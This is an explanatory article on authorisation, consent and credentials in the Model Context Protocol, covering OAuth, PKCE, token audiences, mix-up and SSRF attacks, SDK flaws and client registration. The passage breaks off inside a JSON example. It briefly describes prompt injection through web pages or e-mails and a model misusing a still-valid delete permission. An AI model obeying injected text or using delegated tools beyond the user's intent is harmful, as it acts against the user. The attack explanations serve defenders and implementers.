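# Authorisation, user consent and credentials in the Model Context Protocol

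## What is the Model Context Protocol, and what needs permission in it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. A developer who wants AI assistants to search a company database can write one MCP program for it, which works with every AI application that supports the standard. Without a shared protocol, the developer would have to write a separate connection for each assistant.

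Some of these programs only look up the weather, but others read private mail, change customer records or run commands on the user's computer, so somebody has to decide what each program may do and for whom. The current rules are in the specification's 28 July 2026 revision, which uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that an implementer may set aside with good reason. Quite a few protections that a user might take for granted are only recommended.

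### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor VS Code. It contains the language model, or a connection to it, and one client for each server in use. Each client uses MCP to communicate with its server, a program that mainly offers tools. A tool is a single operation, such as reading a document or running a command, with a name, a description and a format for its inputs.

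The host has most of the responsibility. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), it decides which connections to allow, enforces consent and keeps the full conversation. Each server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

The isolation between servers is incomplete because the model writes the inputs for every call using the conversation as context, including results from other servers. A sentence from a private e-mail fetched by one server can end up in a search query sent to another, and only the host can detect this.

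### One call, from the tool list to the result

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the lease on a flat, and the lease is stored in an online document service that runs an MCP server. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools, and the host passes their names, descriptions and input formats to the model along with the user's question. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to leave out tools that the caller has no permission to use.

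The model picks a tool, here one named `read_document`, and fills in the inputs. It does not contact the server itself. Its choice reaches the host as structured text, and the host can forward it, ask the user about it or drop it. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but prescribes no particular way of asking. If the call goes ahead, the client sends a message like this:

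```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_document",
    "arguments": { "path": "home/lease-2026.pdf" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first line names JSON-RPC, a common convention for sending requests as structured text. The `id` lets the client match the answer to the request, and `name` and `arguments` contain the model's choice. The `_meta` block gives the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports (none here). Every request repeats this information because MCP has been stateless since July 2026, meaning it no longer relies on a server storing information from earlier requests.

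The message has no field for the user's approval, so the server cannot distinguish a call that a person confirmed from one that the model made unattended. The body does not name the user either, and the server can identify them only from a credential sent alongside the message.

The server must check the inputs and apply its own access rules. It then runs the operation and returns the text of the lease or an error. It may also reply with a request for more input from the user, such as a confirmation or a missing detail, which the specification calls elicitation. The host gives the result to the model, which writes its summary or picks another tool.

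### Where the trust boundary lies

MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying these messages. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a message means the same thing on both. The transports differ in where the server runs and who might be at the other end of the connection.

The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines a transport, called stdio, in which the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the streams programs use to pass text to each other. Outsiders on the network can't reach these streams, so the danger is the server program itself. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that the program runs with the same privileges as the client. Unless something confines it, it can open the same files and make the same network connections. The trust boundary is therefore the launch,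 because the program has this access as soon as it starts.

A server on Streamable HTTP runs as an independent process, usually on another organisation's computers, and the client sends each message as a separate web request. The boundary here is the network connection. The server cannot see the user's disk, but it often holds many people's data and must determine for each request whose data the client may have. It does this with an access token, a credential that shows what its holder may do. The host discloses to the server whatever the model writes into the inputs, and receives text that it cannot verify.

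A local server can use Streamable HTTP instead of stdio, but a hostile web page may then be able to reach it through the user's browser. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the page makes its domain name point to the user's machine so that it can communicate with the server there. To block this, the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires servers to check the `Origin` header, which names the site behind a browser request. It recommends, but does not require, authentication and, for local servers, accepting connections only from the same machine.

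Authorisation is optional in MCP. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines a method that implementations using HTTP should follow if they support authorisation. Servers on stdio should instead take their credentials from their environment, typically an API key (a long password for programs) that the user put in a configuration setting.

### Four decisions behind one "yes"

Giving an assistant access in an MCP deployment involves at least four decisions, and different parties make and enforce them.

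| Decision | Who usually makes it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection: may the host install this program, or connect to this server? | The user or an administrator | The host |
| Delegation: may this client act for this user, and within what limits? | The user, on a consent page, or an administrator | The server, by checking the token |
| Call: may this operation run now, with these inputs? | The user, or a rule set in advance | The host; the server can also refuse |
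| Reach: which files, networks and processes can the running code touch? | Whoever configures the machine | The operating system or a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach |

A local server that a user installs on a personal computer to read PDF files can also open the folder containing their login keys, though the user may think they have agreed only to a PDF reader. The security guidance requires any client with one-click installation to show the exact command it will run and get explicit approval. It only recommends that the client run the server in a sandbox to limit its access.

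Delegation doesn't determine reach either. A token with the permission `files:read` limits what can be read from the online document store, but it doesn't limit what a local server can access on the disk of the machine it runs on. A local server on stdio normally works without such a token anyway.

Delegation also does not ensure that each individual call is appropriate. If a user lets an assistant delete documents for a tidy-up, the permission still holds an hour later when the model calls the delete tool for a worse reason, and the server will still accept the token. If anything stops that call, it will probably be the host. Approving a call is not enough when the tool executes code, because the command the user approves on the screen can start other programs, and only a sandbox constrains those.

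### OAuth in plain words

MCP handles delegation with OAuth, a family of standards that the web has used for years to let a person give an application access to an account without handing over the password. For example, a woman might want a print shop to make a book from the photographs in her online album. If she gave the shop her password, it could delete her pictures or lock her out. With OAuth, the shop's website sends her to the album company's sign-in page, so the shop never sees her password. She signs in, reads that the shop wants to view her photographs, and agrees. The sign-in service then issues a token to the shop, which presents it to the photo store when it collects the pictures.

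In OAuth's terms, the woman is the resource owner, the print shop is the client, the sign-in service is the authorisation server, and the photo store is the resource server. In MCP, the user is the resource owner, the MCP client asks for access on the user's behalf, and the MCP server is the resource server. The authorisation server may belong to whoever runs the MCP server or to a separate organisation.

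A scope is a named permission attached to the token. The print shop's token has a scope for viewing pictures but none for deleting them. The audience is the one server the token is valid for. If the album company also runs a mail service, that service should refuse the print shop's token, even though it uses the same sign-in page as the album service. MCP requires the client to name the intended server when it requests a token, and requires the server to reject any token meant for another.

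An MCP host may deal with dozens of servers, whereas the print shop deals with one album. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* traces many of the protocol's authorisation problems to this inversion, in which one client talks to many servers, potentially with a different authorisation server behind each, and often discovers them only while running. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) adds the databases and outside services behind the MCP servers. Each extra party increases the risk of accepting a credential from the wrong place.

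Even with every token in order, authority can end up serving the wrong person. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone who lacks that authority induces to use it for them. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, describes the typical MCP case, a server with broad privileges that acts on requests without knowing which user is making them. (A properly checked token can supply that knowledge; a server that does everything through one powerful account throws it away.)

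Prompt injection targets the model through text in material it reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, which it follows as if it were an instruction from the user. The security company Corgea notes that tools make this more dangerous than it is in a plain chatbot, because the model can act on the planted instruction.

### How the rules changed

MCP had tools before it had authorisation. The first servers mostly ran over stdio, and mcp.directory's *OAuth 2.1 for Remote MCP Servers* says they relied on the local file system for credentials. This suited desktop programs but not an internet service with many customers. There have been five revisions so far.

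| Revision | Main changes to access |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authorisation framework |
| 26 March 2025 | Optional authorisation for HTTP, based on OAuth 2.1; Streamable HTTP introduced |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers must publish resource metadata, which names their authorisation server; tokens tied to one audience |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents, files at web addresses that identify applications, become the preferred form of client registration |
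| 28 July 2026 | Clients check which authorisation server issued a response; stateless core; Dynamic Client Registration, the older way for applications to register themselves, deprecated |

The June 2025 revision changed the design most. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in services, explains that earlier versions treated the MCP server as its own authorisation server. Since June 2025 the two have been separate roles, even where one organisation fills both. The developer of a document server, for example, no longer has to build a sign-in system and can use a specialist service instead.

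The July 2026 release changed authorisation less than its reputation suggests. Tabata counts six refinements and finds no new concept among them, since OAuth deployments had long dealt with the same concerns. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records a larger technical break, the removal of sessions and of the opening handshake between client and server, so software written for earlier revisions needs changes before it can work with the new one. The same document sets a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so older registration methods will stay in circulation well into 2027. Authorisation is still optional, as it was in the Model Context Protocol (2025) text of March 2025.

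### Who governs MCP and who uses it

Anthropic donated the protocol on 9 December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps control of its own technical direction. The eight largest members, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for influence over strategy and spending, according to the trade publication The Stack, but the payment does not give them a vote on the specification.

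A group of core maintainers votes on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification and meets every two weeks to consider written proposals. The protocol's governance document gives seats to individuals, not companies. The core maintainers include staff of OpenAI and Amazon, so engineers from outside Anthropic, where the protocol began, help decide the rules. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, appoint and remove the core maintainers and can veto any decision. Soria Parra co-invented MCP at Anthropic. Delimarsky, a co-author of the authorisation specification, also worked at Anthropic when he became a lead maintainer, according to an April announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

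Use of the protocol has grown very fast by every available measure, though none shows how many people use it. The usual measure is monthly downloads of the software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code for building clients and servers. There were 97 million in December 2025. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* that Anthropic put the figure above 700 million by 24 November 2026. Automated systems that rebuild software many times a day inflate such numbers.

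Tool calls measure actual use more closely. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users in August reached 98 times their January level. That multiple is large, but it depends on how low the January level was.

AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) counted 78,140 listings of MCP servers on 5 December 2026, nearly all from the official registry. Only 24,806 of them name a package whose installs can be counted, and ten listings account for about 65% of the installs in that group. Public data doesn't show how many users the other 53,334 have.

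## How does a client get access to a remote server?

To use a protected remote server, a client needs an access token from an authorisation server that the remote server trusts. It usually gets one by sending the user to a sign-in page in the browser. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 authorisation rules describe this exchange. Authorisation is optional, so a server that offers only public data can do without it. Servers on stdio SHOULD NOT use this flow, and anyone who builds a custom transport MUST follow the established security practices for the underlying protocol.

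Suppose the document service holding the user's lease runs its MCP server at `https://files.example.com/mcp`, and another company handles sign-in at `https://login.example.net`. When the user first adds the server to a desktop assistant, the client has only the server's address.

### From the first refusal to the sign-in page

The client sends an ordinary request without a token. The file server refuses it with status 401, the web's standard code for missing or invalid credentials:

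```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
  resource_metadata="https://files.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The `scope` value, which servers SHOULD include, names the permission the request needed. The `resource_metadata` value is the address of a short public file, called protected resource metadata, that lists the authorisation servers the file server works with. MCP servers MUST publish this file and clients MUST use it. In the protocol's November 2025 revision, a server could leave the address out of the 401 reply if it kept the file at one of two standard locations, and clients had to look there. If the file lists several authorisation servers, the client chooses between them.

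Here the file lists only `login.example.net`. The client now fetches a second file, the authorisation server's metadata, which gives the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, each define a version of this file. The authorisation server MUST offer at least one version, and the client MUST support both. The metadata also contains the issuer, a web address that serves as the authorisation server's official identifier. The client MUST record the issuer before it opens the browser.

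The client also needs an identifier of its own that the authorisation server accepts. It then opens the user's browser at an address like this one (with line breaks added and the usual encoding removed):

```
https://login.example.net/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example.org/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://localhost:8765/callback
  &scope=files:read
  &resource=https://files.example.com/mcp
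  &state=9fQ2xLr7TzVb
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

The user signs in on the authorisation server's page, sees the assistant's request to read files, and approves it. The authorisation server then sends the browser to the redirect address with an authorisation code attached. In this case the redirect address is on `localhost`, the user's own machine, where the assistant is waiting for the code.

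Several rules protect the browser sign-in. The authorisation server's addresses MUST all use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, and the redirect address MUST use HTTPS or point to `localhost`. The authorisation server MUST check that the redirect address exactly matches one on record for the client, so that an attacker can't have the code sent elsewhere. Clients SHOULD check that the `state` value returned with the code matches the random string they sent, so that they don't accept the result of a sign-in they never started.

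### From the code to the token

The client has to exchange the code for an access token, because the file server doesn't accept the code itself. It sends the code directly to the authorisation server, together with a one-time secret and the `resource` value again, and gets the token in return. Browser addresses leak easily through the browsing history, server logs and other programs on the same device, so OAuth passes only a short-lived code through the browser and delivers the token over a direct connection.

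From then on, the client MUST send the token in the `Authorization` header of every request and MUST NOT put it in the web address. The file server MUST validate the token and MUST respond with another 401 if it is invalid or expired.

Implementations that don't fully check every request have had security flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes a 2026 flaw in the official Python SDK, whose server code matched requests to an existing session by the session's identifier alone. Anyone who learned or guessed the identifier could send messages in another user's session, whatever token they presented. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance says that servers MUST NOT use sessions for authentication, and the July 2026 revision has since removed sessions from the protocol.

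### What an intercepted code is worth

A desktop application can't keep a permanent secret, because anyone who installs it can extract the secret. Its client identifier is also public. Without further protection, a malicious program that intercepts the authorisation code on its way back to the application could exchange the code for the user's token.

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this with a secret that the client makes up afresh for each sign-in. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random string, the verifier, and computes a challenge from it:

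challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 turns any text into a 256-bit fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse, and BASE64URL writes the fingerprint in characters that are safe in a web address. The client sends the challenge through the browser and keeps the verifier until the token exchange. The authorisation server stores the challenge with the code. When the client sends the verifier, the server computes its fingerprint and issues a token only if it matches the stored challenge. The challenge in the example address comes from the PKCE standard, where the verifier is `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk`.

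With PKCE, a thief who copies the code and the entire browser address still can't get a token. They have the challenge but need the verifier, which has 2^256 possible values if the client generates it from 32 random bytes, as the standard recommends. PKCE also stops a thief who feeds the stolen code into their own session with the genuine application, because the application then sends the verifier from the thief's sign-in, which doesn't match the victim's code.

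The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to implement PKCE and, when technically capable, to use its SHA-256 method, called S256. The older alternative, `plain`, uses the verifier as the challenge, so anyone who reads the browser address can see the secret. Clients must also refuse to continue if the authorisation server's metadata lists no challenge methods. A server that doesn't support PKCE would probably ignore the extra values, and the sign-in would appear to work.

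This refusal doesn't protect against an authorisation server that advertises PKCE but enforces it badly. In May 2025, a Cloudflare library for adding OAuth to MCP servers implemented PKCE, but an attacker could make it skip the check, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-4144* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Cloudflare has fixed the flaw.

### When a token for one server reaches another

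The access token in the example might contain the following information. (MCP doesn't prescribe a format, but this one is common.)

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.net",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1785931200
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the user, the audience, the scope and the expiry time. The authorisation server signs the token, so nobody can change these values unnoticed. But anyone who holds the token can use it, and the file server receives a copy with every request.

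Suppose the user's employer keeps its archive on a second MCP server, which uses the same sign-in company and the same name, `files:read`, for its reading permission. An intruder who has broken into the file server takes the user's token and sends it to the archive. The signature is genuine, the user has an account there, the scope is right and the token hasn't expired. Only the `aud` value is wrong. The archive MUST compare this value with its own address and reject the token with a 401. If it skips the comparison, the intruder can use the token stolen from the file server to read whatever the user can read in the employer's archive.

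The audience in the token should come from the `resource` value that the client sent. Clients MUST include this value in both the browser address and the token exchange, and it MUST be the MCP server's canonical address. They SHOULD use the most specific address they can, because several MCP servers may share one domain under different paths. They MUST send the value even to an authorisation server that ignores it, though it has little effect there because the client can't force the authorisation server to restrict the token.

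GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes a flaw in FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers. Its sign-in component ignored the `resource` value and issued every token for a base address that the developer had set at start-up, so a token obtained for one MCP server could work at another.

The second failure was on the receiving side, where the official TypeScript SDK did not check whether a token was meant for the server that received it, as Cornelißen reported in *MCP-SDK* (2026). Developers could add the check to their own token-verification code, but the SDK did not require it. The maintainers published the advisory on 20 October 2026, sixteen months after the specification first tied tokens to one audience.

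Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 add the check but leave it off by default. To turn it on, a developer has to tell the SDK which audience to expect and return each token's audience from the verification code. If the developer only sets the expected audience, the server rejects every request, so the developer will notice. With neither step, the server works normally but is still open to the attack. The audience rule also forbids servers from forwarding the client's token to other services, which have to issue their own tokens.

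### The mix-up attack

PKCE and the audience check both depend on the client sending the code to the right authorisation server. That is hard to guarantee when the client finds some of its authorisation servers through the metadata of MCP servers that the user added without much thought.

In a mix-up attack, someone who controls one authorisation server gets the client to hand over a code that a different, honest one issued. Duende Software (2026), a company that makes sign-in software, outlines the steps. Applied to the example, they look like this:

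1. The user adds a hostile MCP server, whose metadata names an authorisation server run by the attacker. The client opens the browser there.
2. The attacker's authorisation server immediately redirects the browser to `login.example.net`, where the user has a real account.
3. The user sees the genuine sign-in page and approves the request.
4. `login.example.net` sends a code back to the client.
5. The client still has the attacker's authorisation server on record for this sign-in, so it sends the code there.

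PKCE does not prevent the attack, because the client sends the attacker the verifier along with the code, and the attacker can redeem both at `login.example.net`. The `resource` value does not prevent it either, because the request passes through the attacker, who can change the value.

The July 2026 revision addresses the attack with a value called `iss`. The honest authorisation server adds its own issuer to the response in step 4, and the client compares it with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser. In the attack the recorded issuer is the attacker's and the returned one is `https://login.example.net`, so the client stops before it sends the code anywhere. What a client MUST do depends on whether the metadata of the authorisation server on record advertises `iss`, and on whether the response contains it:

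| Metadata advertises `iss` | Response contains `iss` | The client MUST |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer and stop if they differ |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer and stop if they differ |
| No | No | Continue |

Clients must compare the issuer values as exact strings and MUST NOT change them first, even by removing a trailing slash. This rule also applies to error responses. If the issuer in an error response doesn't match, the client MUST NOT show the response's error text to the user.

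The third row matters most against the attack above. The client has the attacker's authorisation server on record, so it reads that server's metadata, where the attacker has no reason to advertise `iss`. If the honest authorisation server still includes `iss` in its response, the client detects the attack because the value doesn't match the server on record. Otherwise, the fourth row applies and the attack succeeds.

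*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), the proposal behind the rule, discusses another defence, in which the client uses a different redirect address for each authorisation server and so can tell where a response came from. But the registration method that MCP now prefers relies on a fixed file of redirect addresses, which can't include one for every authorisation server the client will use.

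The third row also departs from the OAuth standard, which recommends that clients discard a response containing `iss` if the server's metadata doesn't advertise it. Lauber points out that authorisation servers often start sending `iss` before they update their metadata, so discarding these responses would block legitimate sign-ins without making anyone safer. Some hosts take the code from the redirect address but don't pass `iss` to their SDK. Under the second row, their sign-ins will fail until the developers change this.

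Authorisation servers SHOULD send `iss`, rather than MUST, because many don't yet support it. The specification's maintainers expect a later revision to make this a MUST. Until then, the rule doesn't protect users whose authorisation server doesn't send `iss`, even if their client follows it.

### The September 2026 flaw in the Python SDK

The `iss` comparison works only if the recorded issuer is authentic. If the client takes the issuer from a forged file, it compares the response with a value the attacker chose.

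In September 2026, the maintainers of the official Python SDK described a flaw of this kind in a security advisory. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), clients built on the SDK did not always check the sign-in details they received from an MCP server. A malicious server could name the attacker's authorisation server, or serve sign-in metadata that named the user's real service but directed the credentials elsewhere. Either way, the client sent its client secret (a long-lived password that identifies the application), the authorisation code and the PKCE verifier to the attacker, who could exchange them for a valid token at the real service.

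An `iss` check alone would not stop the version of the attack that uses forged metadata, because the forged file names the same issuer that the real service puts in its response. An older OAuth rule, which Lauber's proposal restates as a MUST, stops it by requiring the client to confirm that the issuer named in a metadata file is the one whose address the client used to find the file. This works because an attacker can write `https://login.example.net` into a file but can't publish the file at that address.

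The flaw affected four sign-in components. In the interactive one, `OAuthClientProvider`, a person still had to approve the request, but Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, says the approval page was genuine and gave them no reason for suspicion. The Model Context Protocol's official documentation, *OAuth clients*, invites developers to attach this component to their program and "stop thinking about it", so presumably most of them gave it no further thought. Two other components let programs sign in without a person present, and the fourth is a deprecated component from the 1.x versions. The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for the two unattended components and 6.5 for the interactive one. Servers built with the SDK and clients on stdio were not affected.

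Versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 contain the flaw, and 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. Zuplo, which sells software for managing web interfaces, adds that version 1.29.0 also lacked the `iss` comparison. A fixed client works out which authorisation server it expects before it fetches any metadata, and rejects metadata that names a different one.

For programs that sign in on their own, though, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the service their credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. The deprecated component has no issuer setting, so anyone still using it has to switch to one of the two unattended components. Developers also have to clear stored client registrations once, because the older ones aren't tied to any authorisation server. If a client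 may have connected to an untrusted server, The Hacker News advises its owner to replace the client secret and revoke the client's tokens. Many clients will probably run the new version for some time without the intended protection.

### Forged addresses that lead to internal systems

A malicious server can also abuse discovery without stealing any OAuth credentials. During discovery, the client fetches a series of addresses that the server supplies directly or indirectly: the protected resource metadata, then the authorisation server, then the addresses in that server's metadata. The malicious server can set any of these to the address of a system inside the client's network. The client then makes a request from behind the firewall that the attacker could not have made from outside. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF).

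The danger is greatest for clients that run on cloud machines. Cloud providers usually offer an internal address where a machine can get its own credentials, and a client that fetches this address may pass part of the response back to the attacker in an error message. Even a failed request can show which internal systems exist. Some requests in the sign-in flow also send data, which might change something on the receiving system.

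The Model Context Protocol's guidance says that clients deployed on a server MUST consider this risk and take appropriate measures, but it leaves the choice of measures to them. The specific defences are all recommendations:

| Defence | Level | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Require HTTPS for sign-in addresses in production | SHOULD | Requests to the many internal systems that use plain HTTP |
| Block private and reserved network addresses | SHOULD | Direct requests to internal machines |
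| Apply the same checks to every redirect | SHOULD | Harmless-looking addresses that forward the client to an internal one |
| Consider sending discovery requests through a filtering proxy | SHOULD, for operators of clients on servers | Internal requests that the client's own checks miss |

Blocking private addresses is difficult. Attackers can write them in unusual notations that custom filters can miss, so the guidance advises developers against writing their own filters. An attacker can also change where a domain name points after the client checks it but before the client connects. The proxy is probably the most dependable of the four defences, because it doesn't rely on each client handling these details correctly.

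The mcp-security framework used untrusted addresses during discovery without verifying them, according to CraftedSignal, which collects vulnerability notices. The flaw (CVE-2026-45609) affected only installations that let clients register themselves. The Python SDK had a similar problem outside the sign-in flow, so securing discovery alone would not have prevented it. According to GitLab, a server could make the client request an address from its own network or read a local file by putting a reference in its description of a tool's output.

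### How much to ask for, and asking for more

Clients SHOULD request only the scopes they need. A general-purpose assistant can't easily tell which ones, because it has no prior knowledge of the server and each server's developer decides what its scope names mean. The specification therefore gives an order to follow. The client SHOULD use the scopes in the first 401 reply, if there are any. Otherwise it SHOULD request every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the protected resource metadata. If that list is missing too, it omits the `scope` parameter from its request.

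This puts most of the responsibility on the server's developer. In the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to list only the scopes needed for basic use. If the developer takes the name literally and lists every scope, including permission to delete files, clients that follow the specification will request them all on first contact, unless the 401 reply specifies fewer. The user then has to notice the unnecessary permissions on the consent page.

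A client that starts with little can get more later through what the specification calls step-up authorisation. In the example the client has a token with `files:read`. The user now asks the assistant to save its summary next to the lease, and the file server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:write",
  error="insufficient_scope",
  resource_metadata="https://files.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
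```

Status 403 means the token is valid but doesn't permit the operation. Servers SHOULD name all the scopes the operation needs in a single reply, so the user doesn't have to approve them one by one. Clients MUST treat these scopes as authoritative for the current operation, even if they don't appear under `scopes_supported`.

The client now starts a new sign-in. It requests the union of the scopes it asked for before and the ones in the refusal:

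{files:read} ∪ {files:write} = {files:read, files:write}

If the client requested only `files:write`, the new token might not allow it to read. Its next attempt to open the lease would then fail, so it would ask for `files:read` and lose permission to write. This cycle could repeat indefinitely. To try to prevent this, the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommended that servers include the existing scopes when refusing a request. Since July 2026, the client has had to keep track of those scopes, and the server only has to name the ones the current operation needs.

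Clients that act for a user SHOULD attempt the step-up. Clients that act on their own behalf MAY attempt it or give up immediately. The client should retry the original request no more than a few times and then treat the refusal as permanent, since a badly configured server could otherwise send the user through repeated consent pages. Servers MUST recognise when a broad scope includes a narrower one. For instance, if the file server has a scope for full control of the files, it can't reject a token with that scope for lacking `files:read`.

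Step-up authorisation makes it practical to begin with narrow permissions, but the union of requested scopes only grows. Even if the user only wanted to save one summary, every later token the client requests this way will include permission to write. After a year of varied tasks, a token may include nearly every scope the server has. To narrow it again, somebody has to revoke the access or start over with a smaller request.

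### Staying signed in

Authorisation servers SHOULD issue short-lived access tokens, so that a stolen token works only briefly. If the example token lasted an hour, the user would have to sign in again every hour. To avoid this, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user.

The authorisation server decides whether to issue a refresh token, and clients MUST NOT assume that it will. A client that wants refresh tokens SHOULD declare this in its registration details. It MAY also request the `offline_access` scope if the authorisation server's metadata lists it. MCP servers SHOULD NOT ask for this scope, because they only need a valid access token, regardless of how the client obtained it.

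A stolen refresh token is worse than a stolen access token because the thief can keep renewing their access. Clients MUST therefore keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit. For applications that can't keep a permanent secret, such as the desktop assistant, the authorisation server MUST also rotate refresh tokens. Each time the client uses one, it receives a replacement and the old one stops working. If a thief copied the old token, either the thief or the client will eventually present a token that has already been used, and the authorisation server can then cancel the whole series of tokens.

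In 2026 the official Python and TypeScript SDKs both had flaws in which a client followed redirects to unrelated domains and sent them its credentials. According to GitLab, the Python SDK forwarded custom headers, such as those containing API keys, and for some kinds of redirect also resent the request body. Cornelißen notes that the requests resent by the TypeScript SDK could include refresh tokens and client secrets. The fixed TypeScript client (1.32.0 or 2.3.0) follows redirects only within the same origin, without extra configuration. Credentials that may already have leaked stay valid after the update, so their owners have to replace them.

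## How does the authorisation server know which application is asking?

Before `login.example.net` asks the user to let an assistant read their files, it needs the assistant's name, which it shows on the consent page, and the redirect address that will receive the authorisation code. If either is false, the user may approve the wrong program. The Model Context Protocol's blog gives the example of a malicious client that calls itself Claude Desktop, a name that gives the user little reason to refuse.

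An application supplies these details through client registration. The print shop's developer knows which album company the shop will work with, so they can fill in the company's registration form in advance and receive a client identifier and a secret. In MCP, the user chooses the server, often by pasting its address into an assistant. The assistant's developer and the server's operator may never have heard of each other's software. An assistant might need to use any number of authorisation servers, so its developer can't register with them all. A desktop assistant also can't keep the kind of long-term secret that the print shop uses to prove its identity.

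The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) offers three methods:

| Method | Who vouches for the name and redirect address | What the authorisation server stores | What an impostor can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration by hand | Whoever fills in the form, and anyone who reviews it | A permanent record | The identifier of a real desktop application |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Only the client itself | A record for each installation | Any name, with the impostor's own redirect address |
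| Client ID Metadata Document | The owner of the domain that hosts the document | A temporary copy of the document | Any name under the impostor's own domain, or the identifier of a real desktop application |

A client that supports all three methods SHOULD first try an identifier it already has for the authorisation server, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration. If none is available, it asks the user to enter the client's details.

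### Registration by hand

A person enters the application's details at the authorisation server and receives an identifier. The developer can build this identifier into the software, or users can register the application themselves and paste the identifier into its settings. Oracle's *Registering an MCP Client* describes a typical form, in which an administrator enters a name and a description, then chooses between a public client, which runs on a desktop or phone and can't safely store secrets, and a confidential one, such as a web application.

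Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, consider registering in advance the best method when the application and server already have a relationship. It doesn't suit those that have none, because a developer can't register with a server created after the application ships, and users would have to manage a separate identifier for every server they try.

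A reviewer can check an application's details before they take effect, but can't tell which program will later use its identifier. Web applications have two protections that desktop applications lack. If an impostor copies a web application's identifier, the authorisation code still goes to the real application's website, and the impostor doesn't have the application's secret.

### Dynamic Client Registration

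With Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends its name and redirect addresses to a registration endpoint and gets an identifier back in the response, without involving a person. The mapping company HERE registers its MCP clients this way and doesn't issue them a secret. It accepts a name of up to 256 characters, which it shows on the consent page, and one to ten redirect addresses. Each address must use HTTPS or point to the user's own machine.

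These checks test the form of an address but don't establish who owns it. An attacker can register under the name of a well-known assistant, give a redirect address on their own website and send the victim a link to the genuine sign-in page. If the victim approves, the code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the sign-in and already has the verifier. According to the blog, this form of impersonation takes the least effort, since the attacker only has to get someone to click a link and consent.

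The method also creates work for whoever runs the authorisation server. A person who uses Claude Desktop on a Windows computer and a Mac creates two registrations. An administrator may find thousands of registrations for one application, with no reliable way to approve or block it as a whole. Anyone on the internet can add registrations, so the operator has to limit how quickly they are added or risk the database filling up.

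Deleting old records causes a different problem. A client with a deleted identifier still sends its user to the sign-in page. The authorisation server no longer has a redirect address for that client, so it can't safely send the browser back with an error. The user sees an error page, and the client isn't notified that it should register again.

### Client ID Metadata Documents

A Client ID Metadata Document removes the registration step. The client's maker publishes a small file, and the file's web address becomes the client identifier. All installations of Claude Desktop can then share one identifier, as GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* points out, and GitLab doesn't have to maintain a database of them. The assistant in the lease example might publish this document at `https://assistant.example.org/client.json`:

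```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example.org/client.json",
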